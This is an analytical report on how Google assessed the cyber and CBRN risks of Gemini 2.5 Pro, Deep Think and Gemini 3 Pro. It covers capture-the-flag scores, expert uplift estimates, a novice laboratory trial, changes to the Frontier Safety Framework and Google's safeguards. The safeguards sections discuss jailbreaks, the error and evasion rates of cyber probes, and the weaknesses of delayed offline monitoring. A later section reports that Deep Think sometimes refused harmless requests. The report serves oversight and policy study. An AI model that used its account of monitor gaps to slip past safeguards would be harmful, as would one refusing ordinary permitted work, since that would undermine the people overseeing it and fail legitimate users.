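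The argument behind this is fairly good. If a model cannot help with work that makes up more than a tenth of an attack's cost, it cannot make the attack ten times cheaper, however good it is at the rest. Attacks on well-defended organisations seem likely to involve at least that much expert work. A model that fails most expert-level challenges, even with dozens of attempts at each, is therefore probably some distance from a tenfold cost reduction.

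The argument has two weak points. A model that fails a challenge may still help a skilled human who can supply the missing step. The number of failed challenges also doesn't measure cost, since the eight hard ones that the 03-25 version failed could correspond to the most expensive parts of an attack or to fairly cheap ones. Rodriguez and colleagues broke down the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash by skill, but Google did not publish the same breakdown for any Gemini 2.5 model.

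On balance, "CCL not reached" looks right for the version that triggered the alert. It solved a third of the hard challenges and fewer than half of the medium ones, even though one success was enough to count a challenge as solved. The case is weaker for the June release, which solved half of each. Solving half the challenges is still far from cutting costs by nine-tenths, but the verdict for that release depended more on how the solved and failed challenges related to real expenses.

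Expert review could settle some of this. For Deep Think, Google says that cybersecurity experts examined the results after the tests and decided whether the model had reached the CCL. They used both the scores and the trajectories, which are records of what the model did at each step. An expert can see from the trajectories, but not from the scores, whether a model failed because it didn't know how to proceed or because of a slip that any competent attacker would correct, and whether it succeeded through real skill or because of a flaw in the challenge.

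Google does not report how many experts reviewed the trajectories, what they found, or whether they disagreed. It again explains the verdict by saying that the model struggles with the harder challenges, which a reader could have guessed from the scores.

The May model card doesn't describe a comparable review for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google describes more basic checks. For each test environment in the older suite, it looked at one or more successful attempts, or at a failed one if there were no successes. It also used AI to look for obvious cheating and found none. These checks help show that the tests worked properly, but they don't establish how much money a given score would save an attacker. Google's experts may well have considered that question for 2.5 Pro too, without Google mentioning it.

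Google's published results do not convert performance on the challenges into costs for attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed a "cost differential score" to combine results across the basket of attacks, and had published a chart of the potential savings at each stage, based on the models of the time. Google released neither for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Deep Think. A reader therefore cannot tell whether it thought these models cut the cost of attacks by 10% or by a factor of five, since either would be consistent with "CCL not reached".

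Other developers have the same difficulty. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and it is unclear which combination of evidence would be enough. It is also unclear how test performance translates into risk. But Google was in a better position than most to attempt an answer, because it had defined its threshold as a number and surveyed experts about the costs to which that number applied. Even a wide range for the estimated saving would have been more useful to readers than another count of solved challenges.

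For the technical report *Gemini 2.5*, external groups tested the 05-06 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on simulated company networks with realistic weaknesses, and tried to include complications such as noisy data and active defences. They looked at whether the model could improve an attacker's skills or speed up repetitive work. They found it capable at cybersecurity tasks and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's own tests showed progress in the same direction, and the external tests usefully complement them because the conditions were more realistic. But the published summary includes no scores or cost estimates, and Google DeepMind's own specialists judged whether the findings crossed a CCL.

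External testing of Deep Think was still under way when Google released the model. Google reported in August that interim results from this testing showed cyber capabilities similar to those of previous models. Google's own benchmark had shown an improvement, mostly on medium challenges, but neither set of tests suggests a sudden leap.

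## The CBRN assessment of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

No program can score how much closer a model brings someone to a weapon, the way one can check capture-the-flag results in cyber tests, so Google relied on indirect evidence to assess Deep Think's CBRN capabilities: multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions graded by specialists, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model. Outside groups also ran their own tests. Google notes in the August model card that it tested the model's capabilities without the safeguards it added for launch, so the results describe what the model could do rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

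### Multiple-choice tests

The published results cover three benchmarks from outside Google. One is an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the finished test has 322 questions and includes original photographs and microscope images. Google also used parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and the biology and chemistry sections of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which measures hazardous knowledge indirectly.

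Google averaged the results of 100 runs and shuffled the answer options each time, which evens out random variation and any bias toward options in a particular position, such as the first. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark.

Google considers the knowledge in these tests necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that fails them is therefore probably not dangerous, but passing them does not show that a model has reached the CCL.

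By 2025, biology benchmarks were also becoming less useful for ruling out risks from models. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The post argues that companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out risks only while models did worse than experts.

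In the spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro had also achieved what Google called statistically higher scores than its predecessors on all three benchmarks, but there had been no CBRN alert, so record scores were evidently not enough to trigger one.

### Open-ended questions

Each open-ended question covers one short step of a longer process. The questions range from ones a layperson might ask to ones that would challenge someone with a doctorate and many years of experience, and they vary in the type of attacker, the equipment and the intended harm. Specialists judged the answers on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and how far someone could act on them.

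Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models did to the same prompts, and its answers were sometimes more accurate. Google found some of them precise, realistic and potentially actionable. But the model did not consistently or completely get a user through all the key bottleneck steps, the complex steps that an attack requires.

This is more informative than a multiple-choice score, because a written answer can be correct and still too vague to use. It still does not measure uplift. The specialists graded separate steps, so their grades do not show whether a user could combine the answers into something that worked. Specialists also see at once what an answer has left out, which a novice may miss. Google's own open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear topics but not chemical ones, for which it relied on the multiple-choice tests and outside groups.

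In May, Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in nearly the same words, including the failure at the bottleneck steps. The open-ended results therefore don't explain why only Deep Think set off a CBRN alert.

### Estimates from fifteen experts

For Deep Think, Google added a more detailed exercise. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific scenarios, covering everything an attacker with few resources would need from start to finish. Google chose the scenarios using early signals from its regular tests, so the experts probably examined areas where the model was already strong. This is a sensible way to search for danger, but it makes the findings less representative of how much the model helps in general.

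Google then surveyed the experts on how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web search in some parts of the process.

Web search fits the baseline in the CBRN definition. It is harder to know what to make of "some parts". If an attack has *n* stages, and *pᵢ* is the chance that an attacker who reaches stage *i* completes it, then:

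chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attacker must complete three stages, with invented success probabilities of 50%, 50% and 2%. The attacker's overall chance is 0.5%. If a model raises both of the easier stages to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 1.6%. If it instead raises only the hardest stage, from 2% to 10%, the overall chance rises to 2.5%. Even perfect help with both easier stages could not raise the overall chance above 2%, because the attacker would still have only a 2% chance of completing the hardest stage.

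Substantial uplift in some parts of an attack could therefore raise the overall chance of success by a little, particularly if the model does little to help with the bottlenecks, or by a lot. In the example, help with the easier stages more than triples the attacker's chance of success but adds only about one percentage point, and the CCL's definition does not specify which figure matters.

Disagreement about the baseline makes this worse. One expert might put an attacker's chance of success without the model at 0.1%, and another might put it at 5%. If both expect the model to double that chance, the first expects an increase of 0.1 percentage points and the second expects an increase of 5. Google did not publish the estimates or their spread, so readers cannot tell how closely the fifteen experts agreed.

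The estimates are also predictions. As Google describes the exercise, the experts judged what an attacker could do with the model's help, but nobody observed inexperienced people trying to use it.

### What outside testers found

Google also pays a small number of specialist groups to test its models with their own methods. These groups had access to the 05-06 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks and could turn off the safety filters.

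To assess chemical and biological risks, a team with expertise in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers on a defined mission. It used the model to draw up a plan within fixed limits on time and resources, and graders judged whether the plan was scientifically and logistically feasible. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the testers often got accurate information about experiments, but found the steps too broad to enable a malicious actor. Another group tested radiological and nuclear topics and judged the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. This group did not measure uplift.

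The planning exercise has an advantage over the open-ended questions because the team had to fit the pieces together. The exercise also favors the model, since experts know what to ask and can fill some of the gaps themselves. If the experts could not get enough detail from the model, a novice would probably have struggled too.

When Google launched Deep Think, the outside groups had delivered only interim results. They found the model effective at distilling complex questions, better at planning, and sometimes specific enough to act on. But its responses varied and occasionally contained errors that only an expert would notice. This is a serious limitation for the low-resourced attacker in the CCL, who may have no expert to check the instructions.

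The interim results seem to place the model below the CCL, though not decisively. Google took them as evidence of some increase in capability, with some limitations similar to those of earlier models, and said testing would continue.

### Why the alert came with Deep Think

Google named the red-teaming and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert. It did not explain this in detail, but the rest of the evidence suggests why. The multiple-choice tests could not show danger, the open-ended answers still fell short at the bottlenecks, and the outside results were mixed and unfinished. Only the red-teaming tested fairly directly how much further an attacker with few resources would get with the model's help, which is the question in the CCL.

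General capabilities probably mattered to the assessment because specialised tests cover only a small part of the long process of developing a weapon. Deep Think scored 60.7% on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although these problems don't involve weapons, a model that is much better at long chains of reasoning may also be better at planning and troubleshooting that the specialised tests don't cover.

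In May, Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro's uplift over open-source search incremental. By August, the experts were reporting substantial uplift from Deep Think in some stages. Part of this change must reflect a more capable model, since Deep Think did better on the tests given to both models. But Google had also started examining uplift more closely, which makes the change harder to interpret. Google said that its work with internal and external experts had improved its ability to identify areas of significant uplift, and it reported no comparable survey for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

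Some of the uplift that the experts found in Deep Think might therefore also have been present in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing the older model in the same way would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Google reported no such comparison.

### From an open question to a verdict

When Google previewed Deep Think, it said it was taking extra time to carry out more frontier safety evaluations, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

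On 1 August, Google based the alert on the model's technical knowledge in certain scenarios and stages, but still could not say whether the model had reached the CCL. It pointed out that a real attack is difficult and prone to failure because it requires specialised skills and restricted tools and materials. Google withheld the details of the scenarios to prevent misuse.

Google was sure that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold but unsure whether it had reached the CCL, the level that describes significant help. Some press coverage confused the two levels. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* says that Deep Think "may have reached" the alert threshold, and that this means it could significantly help people with few resources to develop weapons of mass destruction.

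That doubt lasted until the November report on Gemini 3 Pro, where Google DeepMind wrote that its "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It gave no other details of the analysis. It did not describe any new tests, say whether the same experts had revised their estimates, or give the final results of the outside testing under way in August.

Google DeepMind also did not state whether it used the definition of the CCL from version 2 or version 3 of the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The report's wording suggests the older definition, because the phrase "Under the updated FSF" appears only in the discussion of Gemini 3 Pro, but this is an inference from one paragraph.

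The choice could change the answer, because the expected harm in version 3 also depends on how many people are likely to try. A model could greatly improve one attacker's chances and still add little expected harm if such attackers are very rare. If the analysis used version 3, it did not directly answer the question Google left open in August.

The conclusion may well be right, since the failures at the bottleneck steps and the errors that only experts would notice both support it. But Google already knew about both in August, and it is still unknown why Google changed its mind.

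### A laboratory trial with novices

Later evidence came from a randomised controlled trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which measured what novices could do in a real laboratory with the help of AI models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the November report, Google DeepMind says it considered preliminary results from the trial. It cites the trial in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro but does not say whether the results also influenced the verdict on Deep Think.

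Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published this trial in full in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Panoplia has since become Active Site, a research nonprofit, as the post for METR confirms. The design, the models and the funding from the Frontier Model Forum also match Google DeepMind's description.

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. After everyone had four hours of training in using AI, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet alone and 77 to use AI models as well. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search engines, so the comparison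 was close to the one in Google's definition.

The participants attempted five tasks with low-risk materials over 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Three core tasks represented the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

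The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
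| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants, though the difference for growing cells came close. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 individual steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but without helping many more of them finish.

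Records of the participants' activity suggest some explanations. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors similar to those outside testers noticed in Deep Think. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does. Among participants with AI access, heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

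### How much the trial could detect

The trial's finding of "no significant difference" does not mean that the models gave no uplift, because with only nine successes among 153 people, it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

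After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help, but a very large benefit looks unlikely for these users and models.

Before the trial's results were known, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the share of novices completing the core tasks, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. They overestimated how well novices would do. Google's alert also relied on expert estimates of how much a model would improve someone's chances. Its red-teamers had the advantage of examining the model, but the trial gives reason to suspect that such estimates are too high, which makes the November verdict somewhat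 more plausible.

The trial cannot confirm that verdict, however. Deep Think was released while it was running, but Hong and colleagues do not list it among the models they added. Participants could switch freely between companies' models, so there is no separate result for Gemini. The trial also covered only biology. Participants practised separate tasks in an already equipped laboratory, and did not have to obtain materials, set up the work or combine the tasks into one project.

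The participants also differed from the attackers in Google's definition. Most were undergraduates, and they could work on the tasks only during sessions. A determined attacker could spend longer and learn to use the models better. But half the participants were studying or had studied biological sciences, unlike many would-be attackers. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

Google DeepMind belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which co-funded the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues also thank several Google DeepMind staff for help with the design and operations. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance and analysed the samples blind. These precautions make it unlikely that a funder shaped the result.

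### Later models and more skilled users

The results of a trial like this depend on the users as well as the model. In mid-2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. The same model could give more uplift as people become more practised with it or as better tools are built around it. The post for METR lists both as reasons trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, though its author is unsure whether trials underestimate this overall.

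Newer models may also make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, which left little time for either to affect the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable. Because the study tested novices, it also can't show how much a model would help trained scientists, who are better at spotting its errors and asking the right questions.

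Running such a trial before every release is hardly practical. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR post proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each model.

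## What Google did in response

Google released Deep Think before it knew whether the model had reached the CBRN CCL, so it could not justify the release by saying that the model was incapable of serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls that justification an "inability argument". Once a model reaches a dangerous threshold, the developer has to base its case on safeguards instead. In 2025 Google used an inability argument for cyberattacks and relied on safeguards for CBRN weapons, which probably explains why it disclosed so much more about its CBRN measures.

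### From an alert to a safety case

Under version 2 of the Frontier Safety Framework, an alert alone commits Google DeepMind to little beyond an assessment and an approved response plan. Google DeepMind lists its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as possible approvers. Most plans will centre on safeguards against misuse or theft of the model, but no particular safeguard is compulsory at this stage. Google DeepMind sets no deadline for the plan and does not promise to publish it.

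The obligations are heavier at a misuse CCL, where general release requires an approved safety case. The safety case has to cover how robust the safeguards are, how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. After release, Google DeepMind has to keep the safety case up to date through red-teaming and revised threat models, which describe who might attack and how.

Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The company judges its own safeguards, so a model whose safety case it has approved would presumably not meet that condition.

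Google DeepMind changed this procedure in version 3, published in September 2025, after both alerts. A model at a CCL now needs an approved safety case before any external deployment, including previews, which were previously exempt. Safety case reviews also cover large internal deployments of models that reach the CCLs for machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Other changes loosened the rules. Version 3 drops the commitment that governance bodies will approve plans for responding to an alert, and the statement that such a plan may put deployment or further development on hold. Google DeepMind can still hold back a model at a CCL by rejecting its safety case. After release, safety cases "may be updated" if monitoring makes it necessary, whereas under version 2 Google DeepMind said it would update them.

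Version 3 also lets Google DeepMind consider other companies' releases in a safety case. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may count that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because an attacker refused by one model can use another, but it works less well as a rule for a whole industry. If every developer measures itself against the least careful one, nobody has a reason to be the first to improve, and the total risk may be unacceptable even though each release adds only a little.

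### The cyber response

In the May model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said it would respond to the cyber alert by testing models more often and speeding up work on mitigations. In August, it reported that it had "deployed mitigations" and was still testing more often.

Google published cyber results for the 03-25, 05-06 and 06-05 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then for Deep Think on 1 August. Going by those dates, the tested models came out four to eight weeks apart, a shorter interval than the three months Google DeepMind had aimed for in 2024. This fits what Google promised, although Google was releasing models quickly that summer and might have tested them anyway. Google did not say how often it had tested before the alert or intended to test afterwards.

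Google did not say what its cyber mitigations were, when it introduced them, or whether they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as Deep Think. The August model card describes safeguards in detail only for CBRN weapons. Some of those safeguards could also work against hackers, but Google did not say that it used them that way. It also did not name the body that approved the cyber response plan.

A later paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), describes one kind of cyber safeguard for Gemini. It uses small classifiers called probes, which read a model's internal activity as it processes a request and estimate whether the request is an attempt at a cyberattack. The model produces this activity anyway, so a probe costs very little to run. Checking every request with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of the service.

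A probe can also classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. In one of the best setups tested, it passed on about 8% of requests. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

In tests, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 8.6% of short attack requests. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of legitimate security questions. The last figure is much higher because defenders and attackers often ask nearly the same thing. When setting the probe's sensitivity, the researchers treated a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, since nearly all requests are harmless. They consider their methods far from robust against deliberate evasion.

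This work informed probes that Google DeepMind had deployed in Gemini by January 2026. It is unclear whether they were among the mitigations that Google reported in August 2025, so the error rates can't be used to judge that earlier response.

### The safeguards around Deep Think

For CBRN weapons, Google described a series of measures, beginning with threat modelling. Internal and outside experts worked out how an attacker with few resources might try to cause mass casualties, and looked for the bottleneck steps, where refusing to help matters most. Focusing on these steps also lets the model answer most questions about biology or chemistry. However, the safeguards may miss an attack that the experts did not think of, because its bottlenecks may be different.

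Google's next measure was to block dangerous answers with what it called model-level and system-level interventions, which it did not specify. In general, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Google said it could update its interventions rapidly when it discovered new kinds of misuse.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains why a developer would want both. Training a model to refuse has a relatively shallow effect on its underlying abilities, and it may be impossible to make a model completely robust against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. Different safeguards tend to fail on somewhat different requests, so combining them catches more. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they fail on exactly the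 same requests, the second adds nothing. Real safeguards presumably fall between these two cases, and Google has not published how much the failures of its own safeguards overlap.

Google also limited how many requests a user could make. The limits slow down anyone who tries to extract information by asking repeatedly, and they give the monitoring system more time to detect the attempt.

That system had two tiers. An automated process flagged possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, then examined the flagged prompts and answers. The monitoring ran "offline", meaning separately from the live conversation. This let Google use slower and more powerful methods, but a user could already have a dangerous answer by the time a reviewer saw it.

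Google argues that it can rely on delayed monitoring because making a CBRN weapon takes a long time and would require many interactions with the model. If each interaction independently had a 5% chance of leading to detection (an invented figure), the chance of detection would be 40% after 10 interactions and 92% after 50, so even a weak monitor would be useful against a long project. However, the interactions are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that misses one request will probably miss similar ones, and this would make the chance of detection lower. An attacker who needs help with only one bottleneck might also need far fewer than 50 interactions.

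Human review matters because dangerous requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million were malicious, an automated filter with the error rates of the cyber probe described above would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only about one flag in 78 would be correct, so a company that closed accounts based on these flags alone would mostly punish innocent people. Google said it might disable an account in egregious cases, after a person had confirmed the misuse.

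The last measure was red-teaming the safeguards themselves. Unlike the red-teamers behind the CBRN alert, these testers tried to defeat the protections, including with "universal" jailbreaks that work on many questions. Google said this testing was continual and that it used the results to improve the safeguards.

### The safety case and the security of the weights

Google based its safety case for Deep Think on these measures and the red-teaming results. The same internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed the safety case and decided whether to release the model.

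Google's rules did not clearly require any of this. Version 2 of the framework requires a safety case for "models reaching a CCL" and has no provision for a model that may or may not have reached one. Google described its approach as precautionary, but it also wrote that it had prepared the safety case "as per" the framework. The table compares what version 2 requires with what Google reported.

| Step | After an alert | At the CBRN CCL | What Google reported for Deep Think |
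|---|---|---|---|
| Assess how close the model is to the CCL | Required | Required, since the alert comes first | Under way at launch; verdict still open |
| Response plan approved by a governance body | Required | Required, since the alert comes first | No plan mentioned by that name |
| Safeguards against misuse | Expected in most plans | Required | In place at launch |
| Safety case reviewed before general release | Not required | Required | Reviewed before launch |
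| Protection of the weights at RAND level 2 | Not specified | Recommended | Already in place |
| Safety case updated after release | Not required | Required | Continual red-teaming; no updated safety case mentioned |

Google therefore took nearly all the steps that a model at the CCL would have needed. This was the right way to handle the uncertainty. If Google had waited to determine whether the model had reached the CCL before adding safeguards, it would have had to either delay the launch or release a possibly dangerous model without them.

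The cyber alert also gave Google much more warning than the CBRN alert. Google judged that the model that triggered the cyber alert was below the CCL, so the company had time to prepare for a more capable successor. The first model to trigger the CBRN alert was also the first that might have reached the CCL, so Google needed the safeguards for that same model.

Security was the only part that did not have to change. Google said its protections against theft of the model weights already matched level 2 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. In version 3, Google DeepMind gives examples of what this level may include, such as controls on who can access a model, secure storage, physical security and detection of suspicious activity. It follows the goals and principles of RAND's levels but does not commit to every measure RAND lists.

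Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for the CBRN CCL because the attackers it has in mind have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. This assumes that whoever carries out the attack must also steal the weights. A well-resourced group could steal and leak the weights, and an attacker with few resources would then only need to download them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, but still recommends level 2.

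### Where Gemini 3 Pro's guardrails draw the line

Google DeepMind launched its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, with mitigations for both cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The CBRN mitigations went beyond the formal procedure, which did not require a response plan because the model had not triggered a CBRN alert.

The November report on Gemini 3 Pro is more specific about what the model should refuse than the earlier documents are. An answer breaks the rules if it helps with an attack "in a concrete way". Answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook are acceptable, and the model may help with education, research and defence.

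In cybersecurity, the model may analyse publicly known vulnerabilities and discuss how to write secure code. It may also answer general questions about offensive techniques if the request does not target a particular person or organisation and the answer gives little uplift. For example, it may explain common methods of disguising code, because they are easy to find online.

This is a sensible place to draw the line because the CCLs are also based on how much the model adds to what someone could already do. Refusing to discuss hacking at all would deny security professionals useful help while withholding little from attackers.

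The rule is harder to apply to a long answer or conversation than to a single fact. Every piece of an answer may be in some textbook, yet the model could save an attacker weeks by selecting and ordering the right pieces. Google DeepMind does not explain whether its guardrails judge each piece separately or the combined result, or how they treat a user who falsely claims to be doing research.

### Figures that Google did not publish

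Google has published no figures on how well the CBRN safeguards worked. The model card for Deep Think does not report what share of dangerous requests the model refused, how often the red-teamers succeeded, or how much misuse the monitoring found.

The closest figures in the card come from automated tests of Google's general content policies, which cover subjects such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Deep Think's rate of violations in text was 16.3 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Its score for following instructions while remaining safe was also lower, by 9.9 points, and Google said the model sometimes refused harmless requests. These results suggest that Deep Think was more cautious overall but somewhat less useful. They don't show how it would respond to a determined person with a scientific background who wanted help with a weapon.

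In November, Google DeepMind wrote that it judged its mitigations against cyberattacks to "substantially reduce the risk posed". It had used its study of attack costs to estimate how effective they were, but did not publish the estimate.

The safety case for Deep Think is not public either. Google DeepMind's web page for its frontier safety documents lists the versions of the framework and the report on Gemini 3 Pro, but no safety case. Readers know that an internal council reviewed Google's argument, but not how much risk Google thought remained or what would have led the council to reject the argument.

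A list of failed safeguards would help attackers, so Google has good reason to keep it secret, but overall success rates are much less sensitive. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published error rates for their cyber probes, including on requests designed to evade them, so Google can evidently publish such figures.

### Two similar decisions at other companies

Anthropic had faced much the same problem in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. Around the same time, it released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the older ASL-2 Standard.

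Anthropic's threshold, which resembles Google's, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use CBRN weapons. The two companies' rules differed mainly in how they treated uncertainty. Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic was therefore following a written rule, while Google chose to take similar precautions that its own rules did not clearly require. Outsiders can hold a company to a written rule the next time the same uncertainty arises.

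According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company also started work on the protections before it had a model that required them. Its latest model at the time was Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it expected that models in the near future might need them. An alert threshold is supposed to prompt this kind of preparation. In May, Google announced accelerated work of this kind for cyberattacks, but it did not announce any for CBRN weapons before it disclosed the alert for Deep Think.

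Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard calls for defences against model theft by sophisticated non-state attackers, while Google's reasoning for level 2 starts from attackers with few resources. On paper, Anthropic's standard is more demanding, and it better accounts for the possibility that one group steals a model and another misuses it.

OpenAI made a comparable decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for a user. OpenAI treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that rating brings additional safeguards.

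Within about ten weeks, three leading developers each released a model with extra protections because they could not rule out a serious CBRN risk. This suggests that the tests available in mid-2025 could no longer rule out that the strongest models could help someone build a weapon, though it is only weak evidence that any of them could. Google's caution over Deep Think therefore looks like normal practice for the time.

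Google's decision not to publish its safety case looks less normal. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a public version of the company's argument that its CBRN safeguards met the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic removed proprietary details, information that could help attackers, and some preliminary analysis. The company wrote and redacted the report itself, so the report can't replace an independent review, but it gives outside experts an argument to examine. Google could have published a similar version of the safety case for Deep Think.

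## Gemini 3 Pro under new definitions and harder tests

Google DeepMind did not need a safety case to release Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, because it judged that the model had reached no critical capability level (CCL). Under version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company treats the severe risk from such a model as acceptable. That judgment depends heavily on how the company defines the CCLs, and it had rewritten both uplift levels two months before the release. It had also developed harder hacking challenges with an outside company. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the old hard challenges and none of the new ones.

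### From capability to expected harm

The table compares the definitions in version 3 with those that Google DeepMind used in version 2, when it disclosed the two alerts.

| | Version 2 (February 2025) | Version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Significant help with high-impact attacks, with "cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
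| Baseline for cyber uplift | The AI technology and tooling of 2024 | No generative AI |
| Cyber Autonomy Level 1 | Drastically cheaper complete attacks on organisations with limited security | No such level |
| CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Significant help to "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", and so a substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios", and so additional expected harm at severe scale |
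| Baseline for CBRN uplift | No generative AI | No generative AI |

Under version 2, both uplift levels described what a model could do for an attacker. Under version 3, both depend on how much harm would probably follow. Google DeepMind has not published a formula for this, but in the usual sense of "expected harm" it would be:

additional expected harm = N₁p₁H₁ − N₀p₀H₀

Here *N* is the number of attacks people attempt in some period, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm from a successful attack. The subscript 1 stands for a world with the model and 0 for a world without generative AI.

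Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups a year attempt a cyberattack that costs $1 million, has a 10% chance of success and would do $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If a model cuts the cost to $100,000 but the same five groups carry on as before, the expected harm stays the same. If a model cuts the cost only to $300,000 but ten more groups can afford to try, the expected harm rises by $1 billion a year. Leaving aside the savings from 2024 tools, only the tenfold saving would have been enough for the version 2 level, but under version 3 the smaller saving could be more serious.

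The switch to expected harm therefore doesn't, by itself, make the cyber level easier or harder to reach. The new baseline of no generative AI makes it easier, because the savings attackers already got from 2024 chatbots now count. If an attack costs 100 without generative AI, 70 with 2024 tools and 20 with a new model, the model's reduction is 3.5-fold against the old baseline and fivefold against the new one.

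Dropping the autonomy level has the opposite effect, since it removes one way a model could reach a cyber CCL. A model that fully automated attacks on poorly defended small businesses could have reached Cyber Autonomy Level 1. Under version 3, it reaches a CCL only if the attacks count as "high impact", and thousands of small thefts might not. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) do not explain why the company dropped the level in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.

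The CBRN changes are mixed too. The level is easier to reach in that help to medium-resourced actors now counts, and the help no longer has to be with scientific protocols, so assistance with planning or logistics could also qualify. But the help has to matter in "reference scenarios", which are routes to an attack that Google DeepMind has chosen and not published. Help with any other route doesn't count until the company adds that route to the list. Expected harm also depends on how many people try to build weapons of mass destruction, and very few do.

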